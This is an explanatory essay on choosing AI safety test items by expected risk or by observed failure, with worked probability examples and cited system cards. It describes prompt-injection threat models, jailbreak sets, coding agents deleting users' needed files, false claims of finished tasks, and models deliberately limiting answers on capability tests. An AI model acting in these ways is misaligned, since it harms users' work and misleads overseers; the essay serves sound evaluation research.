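# Choosing AI safety test items by expected risk or by observed failure

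## Three ways to choose what an AI safety test contains

An AI safety test set is a collection of prompts, questions, tasks or scenarios that a developer or outside evaluator gives to an AI model to find out whether the model behaves harmfully or could help someone else do harm. Companies run these tests before they release a model, and they commonly publish the scores in a "system card", a document that describes the model and how the company tested it. Companies and governments rely partly on these tests when they make highly consequential decisions about release (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

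No test set can cover every situation a model will meet in use, so its designers have to choose what to include. Suppose a company is about to release a coding assistant, a language model that reads and edits a programmer's files, runs commands and looks things up on the web. The company's security team draws up a threat model, a structured account of how harm could occur, and concludes that an attacker could hijack the assistant by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. Nobody has seen this happen to the assistant. In the logs of a staff trial, the team also finds a problem that the threat model left out. Several times, when a user asked the assistant to tidy a folder, it deleted files the user still needed. The team can write test items based on the threat model or on the failures in the logs, and scores on the two kinds of item mean different things.

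### Running and grading an item

An item pairs an input with a rule for judging what the model does. For a chatbot, the input may be a single message, and a person or program grades the reply. Testing an assistant that acts on a computer takes more work. To test whether it loses files, for example, evaluators build a sealed-off copy of a programmer's machine. They put forty files in a folder, including three pieces of unfinished work that exist nowhere else, and tell the assistant to clean up the folder. When the assistant stops, a short program checks whether those three files are still there.

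Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a trial as one attempt at an item, the transcript as the record of everything the assistant wrote and did, and the outcome as the state of the machine at the end. The difference between transcript and outcome matters because an assistant can write that it left the user's files alone when they are gone. When a simple check isn't enough, evaluators give the transcript to a second language model with written marking criteria, or to a human expert. They also repeat each item, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run. An assistant that spares the files in 75% of trials has about a 42% chance of sparing them three times in a row.

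Graders make mistakes too. Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, first scored 42% on a public test called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found ambiguous tasks and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it required more decimal places. Fixing those faults and using less restrictive software around the model raised the score to 95%.

### Red-team sets and capability sets

A red-team set is a collection of attempts to make a model misbehave. Bengio and colleagues describe red-teaming as a process in which evaluators search a system for vulnerabilities and ways to misuse it, adapting their attacks to how the system responds. The attacks become a test set when evaluators save them and run them on other models. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the unsafe behaviour. For the coding assistant, an item might be a web page with a planted instruction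 to send the user's passwords to a stranger, and the assistant fails if it obeys.

A capability set consists of tasks that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as finding a flaw in a server and breaking in through it. Evaluators run it to learn whether the model could do such things at all, so a high score is the worrying result. A model that declines to help with an attack passes a red-team item, but in a capability test the same refusal hides whether the model could do the task. OpenAI counts refusals as successes at the dangerous task when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). This can matter a good deal, since an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time on one set of biology questions.

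*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluators, distinguishes a further type, the propensity evaluation, which measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The deleted files strictly belong there, since no attacker caused the deletion. But unsafe behaviour is the failure in both propensity and red-team items, so the two can be grouped together when choosing items.

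### Expectation, outcome and mixtures of the two

A selection rule is the rule that decides which candidate items enter a test set. An item is expectation-selected if someone chose it because they judged in advance that it was risky or hard. It is outcome-selected if someone chose it because at least one model or deployed system had failed on it. The model whose failures decided the matter is the selecting model. A mixed set uses both grounds, either by pooling items of the two kinds or by applying one rule after the other. For the coding assistant the possibilities look like this:

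| Selection rule | Red-team set (including harmful behaviour without an attacker) | Capability set |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation-selected | Web pages with hidden instructions, which the team writes because its threat model points to hijacking | Break-in tasks on a practice server, which security experts judge to need dangerous skills |
| Outcome-selected | Tidying requests from the logs in which the assistant deleted files | Security puzzles from a public archive that the previous version failed to solve |
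| Mixed | Web pages from the threat model, minus those that failed to hijack the previous version | The experts' break-in tasks, minus those that the previous version solved |

"Failure" means different things in the two columns. A model fails a red-team item by doing the harmful thing, so a set of past failures collects the situations in which a model behaved worst. On a capability item, failure means the model couldn't do the harmful thing, so the set collects tasks that were too hard for the model used to select them. Keeping failed items can therefore make a model look more dangerous on a red-team test and less dangerous on a capability test.

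Real coding agents have a history much like that of the invented one. When OpenAI introduced its Codex agent in May 2025, it focused its additional safety work on four expected risks: users requesting malicious software, hijacking through planted instructions (prompt injection), coding mistakes, and false claims to have finished a task. For a later version, GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI described the harm a successful hijacking could cause, including the deletion of every file on a computer, and built a set of prompt-injection tests for the Codex environment based on this expected risk. The company then observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made while the agent was working. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex to leave such edits alone and wrote a new test to check whether the training had worked. Both accounts involve deletion,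 but the threat model's trigger was a hostile web page, while the observed trigger was an ordinary user editing the same files as the agent, so test items written for the expected risk would have revealed little about the observed failure.

OpenAI chose the capability tests for GPT-5.3-Codex largely by expected risk. It studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm, concluded that each had required the same three skills, and assigned a test to each skill. One test is a set of hacking puzzles, which an in-house expert sorted by the level of knowledge they required. The company now reports results only for the professional level. The history behind these choices was largely about what attackers needed, and a puzzle could be included even if no AI model had failed it.

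Outcome selection is vulnerable to the grading problems described above, since a model can fail an item because the item is broken. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails every one of many trials, the usual cause is a faulty task. A rule that admits items because models fail them will admit faulty items along with hard ones, unless someone reads the transcripts.

### Four questions a test may answer

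The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to decide first why they are testing, because the purpose shapes every later decision. A safety test is usually meant to answer one of four questions, and people who quote the scores often treat them as answers to a different one.

A single confirmed case is enough to show that a failure can happen, so the security team is right to fill its set with the most hostile web pages it can devise, even if real users would almost never meet them. Showing that a failure can't happen is much harder. Bengio and colleagues stress that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the testers had little access or time.

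To estimate how often a failure will happen, developers need test items that resemble real use, in roughly the proportions in which real use contains them. If the assistant deletes needed files in 40% of the items taken from the logs, it will not necessarily do so in 40% of tidying requests, let alone 40% of all requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates on its main set of difficult conversations "are not representative of average production traffic".

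An unrealistic set of test items can still show which of two models is safer if it is equally unrealistic for both, but that condition fails easily. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training) that attacking programs had devised against earlier OpenAI models. The earlier models refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI said was expected because of how the prompts were devised. Some of Astra's lead may well be real, but this test can't measure how much. The review *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that the choice of test can even reverse a ranking.

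Old failures are the right test items for checking whether a known fault has been fixed. Software engineers call a test built from them a regression test, and a sound system should pass nearly all of it. OpenAI ran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against Astra for this purpose. In the invented company, the team reruns the tidying requests from the logs after every change to the assistant, along with some new variants in case the fix worked only for the original wording.

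A set that works well for one of these questions may work badly for another. The tidying requests from the logs are nearly ideal for checking the repair but almost useless for forecasting how many users will lose files. Formulas from probability theory show how far off that forecast would be.

### Real use and the reach of a test

Frequency depends on the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs that a model receives in real use. For the coding assistant, this would be mostly bug fixes and small edits, with some folders to tidy and, very occasionally, a booby-trapped web page. Such mixes are uneven. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, in which sexual content made up about 6% of queries and self-harm about 0.05%. A test with equal numbers of items on each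 subject does not reflect that hundredfold difference. The mix also changes over time as a product gains new tools or its users find new uses for it.

Prevalence is the share of real uses in which a given failure occurs. It depends on how often the risky situation arises and how often the model fails in it. If one request in a hundred asks the assistant to tidy a folder, and the assistant deletes something it should have kept in one of every fifty of those, the prevalence is one in 5,000. The failure rate on a test made up entirely of typical tidying requests would be 2%, which is correct for tidying but a hundred times too high for the product as a whole.

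Coverage is the share of the relevant kinds of failure that a test set can reveal. A large test set can still have poor coverage. For example, the company would learn nothing about lost files from testing a thousand hijacking pages. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% test only for risks that their designers had specified beforehand. Outcome selection can add failures that no designer imagined, but only if a model has already committed them and somebody noticed. Nobody can calculate coverage exactly, because some relevant failures have not yet been found.

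A test is saturated when nearly every current model scores close to the maximum, so it can no longer distinguish a good model from a slightly better one. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a capability test in which models develop attacks from known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a replacement from 20 newer flaws. It also retired two older sets of prompt injections that recent models had saturated. A saturated set can still serve as a regression test, as Anthropic recommends, but developers who want to measure further progress need harder items, and current failures are an obvious source. When OpenAI's earlier set of ordinary safety conversations became relatively saturated, the company built a new one around cases its models still handled badly. Developers can thus replace a test based on expected risk with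 one based on observed failure, without changing the name of the risk it covers.

### Why developers rarely sample at random

The direct way to estimate prevalence is to draw inputs at random from the deployment distribution and count the failures, but severe failures are so rare that this takes a large sample. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work, and an automated monitor flagged 34 cases, or 0.063%, as severe. A case was severe if a reasonable user would probably not have foreseen the action and would strongly object to it. At that rate, a random sample of 500 tasks has nearly a three-in-four chance of containing no severe case. Each task also needs a working environment, a run of the model and a grader. A company with a new product may have hardly any real use to draw from.

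Developers mostly search for failures deliberately instead of sampling prompts at random. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the usual pre-release set as a mix of synthetic, hand-written and real prompts that people picked for being difficult, severe or adversarial. The company now also replays large numbers of past conversations with each new model, which is much closer to random sampling, but it does not expect this method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a run of a million, so OpenAI keeps its adversarial tests.

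## Probability theory: what the selection rule does to a score

Suppose the staff trial of the invented coding assistant produced 10,000 requests that are a fair sample of real use. The team runs the assistant once on each request and keeps the requests on which it failed as a test set. The team then runs the unchanged assistant on that set. The assistant will fail less often than in the first run, when it failed on all of these requests, but more often than in real use. Both gaps depend on how much the chance of failure varies from request to request.

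### Keeping the items that one model failed

Each item i has a failure probability p_i, the share of runs the model would fail if evaluators ran the item a very large number of times. For a language model, p_i can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports repeated runs of fixed prompts on a small open model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it. About 5.5% of runs failed even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words.

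Write E[p] for the average of p_i over all the candidates. If the candidates are a random sample of real use, E[p] is the prevalence of the failure. An item enters the test set with probability p_i, so a pool of N candidates yields about N × E[p] kept items. To enter the set and then fail again, an item has to fail twice, which happens with probability p_i² if the two runs are independent. The rerun therefore produces about N × E[p²] failures. Dividing failures by items gives

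rerun failure rate = E[p²] / E[p] = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p]

where Var(p) is the variance of the failure probabilities, a measure of how much they differ from item to item. A variance can't be negative, so the expected rerun rate is never below the true one.

Suppose the assistant is reliable on 9,000 of the requests and erratic on the other 1,000:

| Requests | Number | Failure probability | Kept after one run | Failures on the rerun |
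|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 9,000 | 0.01 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Erratic | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 250 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.059 on average | 590 | 250.9 |

The true failure rate is 5.9%, and the rerun rate is 250.9 / 590, or about 42.5%. Erratic requests make up 10% of the candidates but 85% of the test set.

The gap would vanish if every request had the same failure probability, because a failure would then carry no information about the request. At the opposite extreme, if a model always gives the same answer to the same input, every p_i is zero or one, and the model fails every kept item again. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes this case, noting that as long as a model makes any errors, someone can build a test set on which it scores zero, and that this score does not measure the model's ability.

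An error in the failure rate produces a proportional error in the forecast. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes the usual calculation, which multiplies the failure probability by the expected number of queries. For a million requests, the true rate gives 59,000 failures and the rerun rate gives 425,000.

The set also misses more than half of the expected failures. If the team ran all 10,000 requests again, it would expect 590 failures, 251 of them on kept items. The other 339 would come from requests that the rule had excluded, mostly erratic ones on which the assistant happened not to fail the first time.

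Statisticians call the drop from 100% to 42.5% regression to the mean. Some items were selected because the assistant happened to fail them once, and it will often pass them on a rerun. A team that overlooks this will credit its next change with an improvement that would have happened anyway. Suppose engineers retrain the assistant and halve every failure probability. The failure rate on the kept items falls from 100% to about 21%, so retraining seems to have removed four in five failures. Rerunning the old assistant on the same items would give the correct baseline of 42.5% and show that retraining halved the failure rate.

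Requiring two failures in a row removes most of the unlucky entries. Of the 9,000 reliable requests, only about one would get in, compared with 250 erratic ones. The rerun rate is then just under 50%, which is close to the assistant's real failure rate on erratic requests but even further from its failure rate in use.

### Why the selecting model looks worse than its equals

Now let a second assistant, made by a competitor, take the same test. Its failure probability on item i is r_i, and its average over real use is also 5.9%, so the two products are equally safe. An item gets into the set with probability p_i and the competitor then fails it with probability r_i, which gives

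competitor's failure rate on the set = E[p × r] / E[p] = E[r] + Cov(p, r) / E[p]

The covariance, Cov(p, r), is positive when the two assistants tend to have trouble with the same requests and zero when their troubles are unrelated. If the competitor also has 1,000 erratic requests and 9,000 reliable ones, only the overlap matters:

| Erratic requests the two assistants share | Competitor's true failure rate | Competitor's rate on the test set |
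|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5.9% | 42.5% |
| 500 | 5.9% | 22.2% |
| 100, the number expected by chance | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| None | 5.9% | 1.8% |

The selecting model appears seven times as dangerous as an equally safe rival whose failures are unrelated to its own. A rival with unrelated failures would have to fail 42.5% of the time in real use to score as badly. This handicap comes entirely from the selection rule, and a larger pool of candidates doesn't reduce it. Bowman pointed out that any model similar enough to the selecting model should also do very badly on the set, regardless of its ability. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect on language tests and found a clear penalty for models built on the same base as the selecting model.

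How far the failures of two real models overlap is an empirical matter, and software engineers studied the same question for programs long before language models. To protect aircraft and nuclear plants against programming errors, they had separate teams write two versions of the same program, hoping that one would work when the other failed. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews Eckhardt and Lee's probability model of this practice. Each input has a "difficulty", the chance that a newly written program will fail on it. The chance that a second program fails where a first one has failed is then the average squared difficulty divided by the average difficulty, which is E[p²]/E[p] again. If some inputs are harder than others, this is higher than the average difficulty, so programs written independently don't fail independently. In a small worked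 example, a random program fails in 0.58% of uses, but a second program written independently fails in 64% of the uses where the first failed.

Language models show something similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares many models' answers on public tests and finds that they often agree even when both are wrong, and that accurate models agree more than inaccurate ones. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. This isn't quite what the covariance measures, since two models could fail mostly on different questions and still agree on the few that both get wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a closer measure. Each model answers each question several times, and the answers are paired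 across models. Of the pairs with at least one wrong answer, the measure is the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. The questions in these papers mostly test knowledge, and harmful behaviour might overlap more or less. Still, the table's row for chance overlap is probably an idealisation, and most real rivals would fall between 5.9% and 42.5%.

The same arithmetic shows how much a capability set can understate danger when its tasks are chosen by observed failure. Here p_i is the chance that the model fails at dangerous task i. A model that succeeds 94.1% of the time on the full pool succeeds only 57.5% of the time when it retries the tasks it failed once.

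### How wrong answer keys accumulate

Every large pool of candidates contains some items whose answer key or grading rule is wrong. Let m be the share of such items, and suppose that the model always "fails" them, because it gives the right answer and the key demands a different one. Let e be the model's error rate on the sound items. The rule keeps all the faulty items and a fraction e of the sound ones, so

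share of kept items that are faulty = m / (m + (1 − m) × e)

With 10,000 candidates, 5% of them mislabelled, and a model that gets 90% of the sound items right, the rule keeps 500 faulty items and 950 sound ones, so just over 34% of the test set is faulty. If the model gets 99% of the sound items right, the rule keeps only 95 of them with the same 500 faulty items, and the faulty share rises to 84%. A flawless model would then score 16%, because its correct answers to the faulty items would be marked wrong.

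Selecting items with a better model therefore produces a worse set unless somebody checks the answer keys, yet developers often turn to outcome selection because models have saturated their existing tests. Requiring repeated failures reduces regression to the mean but can increase the share of faulty items. Suppose the 90% model fails each sound item at random, one time in ten. Requiring two failures in a row removes nine-tenths of the sound items that failed once and none of the faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 34% to 84%. If the model always fails the same sound items, the share stays at 34%.

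The assumption that a faulty item always counts as a failure is a little too strong. A model can match a wrong answer key by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it. A grader can also overlook harmful behaviour and record a pass, in which case the rule drops an item that should have stayed. Some items have no single right answer. Bowman noted that annotators often disagree because the question calls for judgement, so it is possible to collect a set on which a careful human would score zero. Phang and colleagues found that filtering does favour items with low annotator agreement.

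The same concentration reduces the work of an audit. In the 99% case, all 500 faulty keys are among the 595 kept items, so a reviewer can find them by reading those items instead of the whole pool of 10,000.

### What expectation leaves out

Expectation selection avoids regression to the mean. The experts choose items before the model runs, so its chance failures can't affect which items are included, and a rerun has the same expected failure rate as the first run. This method also doesn't put any single model at a disadvantage, although experts who learned what is risky by watching one company's products may choose items that mildly disadvantage that company's models.

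The trouble lies in the mixture. Divide real use into regions, meaning kinds of situation, and let region h make up a share w_h of real use and a share v_h of the test. If the model fails at rate f_h in that region, then

failure rate in use = Σ w_h × f_h

test score = Σ v_h × f_h

Suppose again that tidying folders makes up 1% of the coding assistant's requests, and that the assistant loses files in 2% of them. Ordinary edits make up 98.9% and never go wrong. Hostile web pages make up the remaining 0.1% and hijack the assistant 30% of the time. The failure rate in use is 0.05%, with 0.02% from tidying and 0.03% from hijacking. The security team, working from its threat model, writes a test that is half ordinary edits and half hostile pages. The assistant fails 15% of the items, 300 times its failure rate in use.

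The team can correct this part of the error if it knows how common hostile pages are in real use. It multiplies each result by an importance weight, the region's share of use divided by its share of the test, and gets 0.03%. It can't recover the missing 0.02% this way, because tidying requests have a sampling probability of zero and the test contains no results from them to multiply. The corrected figure would be 0.03% whether the assistant lost files in none of the tidying requests or in all of them. If the team knows that the omitted region makes up 1% of use, it can conclude only that the true rate lies between 0.03% and 1.03%. If nobody thought of the region, the team can estimate its share only by drawing a random sample of real requests and counting the ones that fit no category on its list.

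Only two of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed were able to bring out entirely unforeseen behaviour.

Outcome selection also misses items that the selecting model never fails, because an item's chance of entering the set is p_i. If a new model has a weakness that its predecessor lacked, a set built from the predecessor's failures won't include items that only the new model fails. Any rule that picks from a pool of candidates can select only items already in that pool.

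### What a run without failures shows

A model may also pass every test item. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in N independent random trials is (1 − p)^N. This chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is very close to 3/N for all but small samples. So after N trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/N. Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death.

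*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to public sets of harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174, under this rule. For the largest set in the comparison, with 2,100 prompts, the limit is one in 701. The paper also calculates the chance that a model with a known fault rate would give no harmful answers in a test. For a model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts, that chance is 73% on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. Evaluators need about 3,000 prompts to cut it below 5%.

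According to Littlewood and colleagues, showing with 99% confidence that a safety system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 demands without a failure. They report that nuclear engineers ran a test on this scale on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in England.

The 3/N bound applies only to the population from which the trials were drawn. For randomly drawn requests, that population is real use. For a written list of harmful prompts, it is at best a hypothetical population of similar prompts, so the bound doesn't apply to customers' requests. Repeating the same prompts also doesn't tighten the bound for other prompts. The stress-testing paper mentioned above collected 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts. If all 9,000 had been safe, the failure rate on those 90 prompts would have had an upper bound of about one in 3,000. But because the study tried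 only 90 different prompts, the model could still regularly fail on as many as 3% of other prompts of the same kind.

The probability that the failure rate is below 3/N depends on what the evaluators knew beforehand, so the bound alone doesn't show that this is 95% likely. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including such knowledge explicitly in the calculation, since supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting advice. If the previous version of a model failed once in a thousand prompts, 300 prompts without a failure are weak evidence that the new version is any better, because the old version would get through 300 prompts without failing about three times in four.

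### Hunting for likely faults or sampling from use

Developers test a model to find and repair faults as well as to measure it. A random sample gives the best estimate, but it may be a poor choice for finding faults to repair. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) worked out when this is the case in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, which compares two strategies for testing conventional software. In "debug testing", testers choose inputs they think are likely to cause failures, while in "operational testing" they draw inputs at random from the distribution expected in use. Programmers fix the program each time it fails, and the better strategy is the one that leaves the lower failure rate in use after T tests.

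The model rests on the idea of a failure region, a set of inputs that a single fix would cure. Region i has a failure rate q_i, the chance that a random input from real use falls in it, and a detection rate d_i, the chance that one debug test hits it. A region survives T debug tests with probability (1 − d_i)^T, and if it survives, it goes on contributing q_i. The expected failure rate after testing is therefore

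debug testing: Σ q_i × (1 − d_i)^T

operational testing: Σ q_i × (1 − q_i)^T

With only one failure region, debug testing does better than random sampling whenever d, the chance that a debug test hits the region, is greater than q, the chance that a random test does. If a fault shows up in one use out of 10,000 and a tester's handcrafted tests hit it once in a hundred tries, 500 of them have a 99% chance of finding it, against 5% for 500 random tests. If a handcrafted test costs fifty times as much as a random one, it has to be more than fifty times as likely to hit the fault to be the better choice.

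With several regions, the result depends on whether the tester guesses correctly where the faults that matter are. A region with a detection rate of zero keeps its whole failure rate however long debug testing lasts. Frankl and colleagues call it the "debugger's nightmare" when testers find and fix one fault after another, but every fault is too rare in use to make any difference.

In one of their examples, the strategy that finds faults more often is less likely to meet a reliability target. A program has one large failure region, which causes a failure in 1% of uses, and five small ones at 0.1% each, for a total of 1.5%. The goal is to get down to 1%, which requires removing either the large region or all five small ones. Each strategy gets six tests. The debug tester divides the inputs into six groups, each containing one of the regions, and tries one input from each group. This gives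 a 50% chance of hitting each small region but only a 1% chance of hitting the large one. The debug tester finds at least one fault 97% of the time and reaches the goal 4.1% of the time. Random sampling finds a fault only 8.7% of the time but reaches the goal 5.8% of the time. The debug tester still leaves a slightly lower failure rate on average, 1.24% against 1.44%, so which strategy is better depends partly on what the developer wants.

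Which method does better also depends on how long testing lasts. In another example, debug testers are good at finding the largest of twenty failure regions but almost never find the other nineteen. After 400 tests, they have achieved a lower failure rate than random sampling. Random sampling catches up at about 1,300 tests. After 10,000, it has reduced the failure rate to 0.07%, while the debug testers remain at 0.19% because they have not found any of the nineteen smaller regions.

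Random sampling hits a failure region with probability q, and fixing that region lowers the failure rate by q, so the expected reduction from the first test is the sum of the q². Dividing this by the initial failure rate gives a ratio of the same form as E[p²]/E[p] from the beginning of this section. Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, used this ratio to compare first tests. In their main example, a debug test was slightly more likely than a random one to find a fault, but the random test removed over twelve times as much unreliability on average, because random tests tend to find the faults that cause failures most often.

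Pizza and Strigini also considered a population of programs, each with its own random set of faults. After about 33,000 tests, the average was nearly seven times better with debug testing than with random sampling. But 1.2% of the debug-tested programs contained a large fault that left them worse than the average untested program, while the share was negligible with random sampling. A developer who fears one very bad release more than a mediocre average might reasonably prefer random sampling.

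When a fault is too rare for random sampling to find, testers can only hope to remove it by searching for it deliberately. But they can't then show that they have succeeded, because for a fault that appears once in ten million uses, the 3/N bound would require about thirty million random trials without a failure.

### From programs to language models

The formulas for debug and operational testing assume that an input which fails once will always fail. Language models violate this assumption, but the survival formula still holds if the size of a region is replaced by the sum, over its inputs, of each input's share of use times its failure probability. However, one clean run no longer clears an input, as it does in a conventional program, because an erratic request like those in the first example passes half of its runs.

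Frankl and colleagues also assume that testers recognise every failure, which is doubtful when a second language model does the grading. Missed failures lower the detection rate of both strategies, while false alarms lead the developers to train the model out of behaviour that was fine.

The assumption about repairs is the weakest. The formulas assume that a fix removes exactly one failure region and creates no new failures, and Frankl and colleagues conceded that this doesn't always hold even for conventional programs. Developers usually repair a language model by training it further, which can change its behaviour on unrelated inputs and may fix the fault only for the wording the testers used. For ordinary software, Littlewood and colleagues describe the cautious approach of treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free trials since the last fix. For a language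 model, every round of training would then reset N to zero. The calculations can still show which faults a test is likely to reveal, but they are poor forecasts of how safe the model will be after the repair.

Operational testing also needs a stable deployment distribution. Ordinary use is roughly stable, at least for a while, but attackers look for inputs that work and then use them repeatedly. A jailbreak that was rare in the month of the sample may be widespread a month later, making its old q irrelevant. For attacks, searching for faults is therefore a fair imitation of what will happen after release.

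The formulas count all failures as equally bad. Frankl and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested applying the formulas separately to each level of severity. Another option is to multiply each q_i by the harm a failure in that region would do. A fault that is a thousand times rarer than another but a million times as harmful then gets a thousand times the weight, and random sampling would almost certainly miss it. This is a strong argument for deliberately searching for failures when the feared outcome is a catastrophe, provided the testers are roughly right about where to look.

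## Reviews of test sets built from expected risks

A developer testing for faults has to decide where to look before finding any. Developers usually start from a document, such as a usage policy, a list of risks or a threat model, and end with thousands of prompts and a rule for grading the answers. Every step involves a judgement that readers can't see in the published score.

### From a usage policy to a prompt

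Anthropic's Usage Policy sets out what customers may not do with its models. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes its standard refusal test, which covers 15 topics from that policy. People wrote the test's 6,000 prompts. Some ask for harmful help, and others ask harmless questions about the same sensitive subjects. The model receives each prompt as a single message, in seven languages, and the main score is the share of harmful requests that get a harmless response.

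Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that, to test longer conversations, policy experts specify an imaginary user's persona, aims and tactics. Another Claude model plays that user, and a grader compares the tested model's behaviour with a rubric for the risk area. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic added a set of this kind on influence operations, with ten conversations for each of 16 scenarios, so the score for all 160 conversations depends on 16 ideas about how someone might misuse the model. In some conversations, the user wants a network of invented citizens to post on real platforms, and gradually reveals the deception.

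Scores depend on the grading rule as well as the prompts. On the standard set, which by then covered 16 policy areas, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests. That was almost two percentage points below Opus 5, and most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name a dose for an injection but explained how to make the injection safer. A drugs worker might approve of that answer, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of the responses it marked as harmful actively discouraged drug use. It grades strictly so that it can see more kinds of failure. The score rose to 99.53% when the model was given the standing instructions it receives on Anthropic's consumer website. That increase of nearly five points was about twice the spread among the five models compared without the instructions.

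### From a danger threshold to a task

Capability tests start from a threshold instead of a list of forbidden uses. Anthropic defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

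Evaluators can't test for either threshold directly, because that would mean building the weapon, so they break the threat down into skills and look for harmless tasks that need the same skills. For CB-1, one of Anthropic's tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-written questions about work with viruses. A high score shows that a model can supply much of what a virologist knows. To conclude that the model has reached the threshold, evaluators must also assume that a beginner could get this knowledge from the model and then apply it in a laboratory.

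A cyber test can stay closer to the feared act. ExploitGym, which university researchers built with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, tests one stage of an attack, turning a known software flaw into working attack code. Its 869 items use real flaws: 502 in ordinary programs, 181 in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and 186 in the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and it must break in far enough to read a secret it has no permission to see. The software generates a new secret each time, so reading it is good evidence that the attack worked. A language model then checks that the attack used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's runs, the tested model did this check itself, which is a weak safeguard against lenient grading.

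The items come from records of software faults, so no AI model had to fail on them first. The designers' threat model still determines what the score leaves out. The attacking AI doesn't have to choose a target or find the flaw, and nobody is defending the system.

### Two reviews of existing sets

Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 safety benchmarks using the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk-management grid that classifies risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they have evidence of how the risks arise. Of the benchmarks, 170 test only for risks specified beforehand, using fixed triggers such as a standard list of jailbreaks. Another 33 test for new ways to trigger a known kind of failure, for instance by automatically rewriting prompts. Five cover problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers usually ignore, such as poor performance on inputs unlike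 the training data. Only the remaining two could bring out unforeseen behaviour.

These counts describe how the benchmarks work and don't measure how many harmful failures the benchmarks miss. Designers could at least say what they left out, but only 72 of the 210 benchmarks document the limits of their coverage.

The scoring is cruder than the choice of topics. Pass or fail rates are the main or only measure in 166 benchmarks. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for the boundaries between severity levels. When only the pass or fail rate counts, a model that gives mild offence in ten conversations can score worse than one that explains how to make a poison in nine.

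To show how far a benchmark score can be from real exposure, Yu and colleagues took the share of test prompts on a topic that Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, did not refuse and multiplied it by the share of real chatbot queries on that topic. This is a simple form of importance weighting.

| Topic | Refusal rate on the test | Share of real queries | Unrefused queries, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
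| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 in 91,000 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 1 in 15,000 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1 in 650 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1 in 110 |

The failure rate on the test is seven times higher for sexual content than for self-harm, and after weighting it is about 800 times higher. The paper reports about 1 in 90 for violence and 1 in 830 for sexual content, but those figures don't follow from its formula and inputs. The method also assumes that the test prompts on each topic resemble users' real queries about it. Designers who start from expected risks mostly write plainly harmful requests, while many real questions about sex or violence are harmless. The last column is therefore better evidence of how much weighting can change the failure rates than of how often users are harmed.

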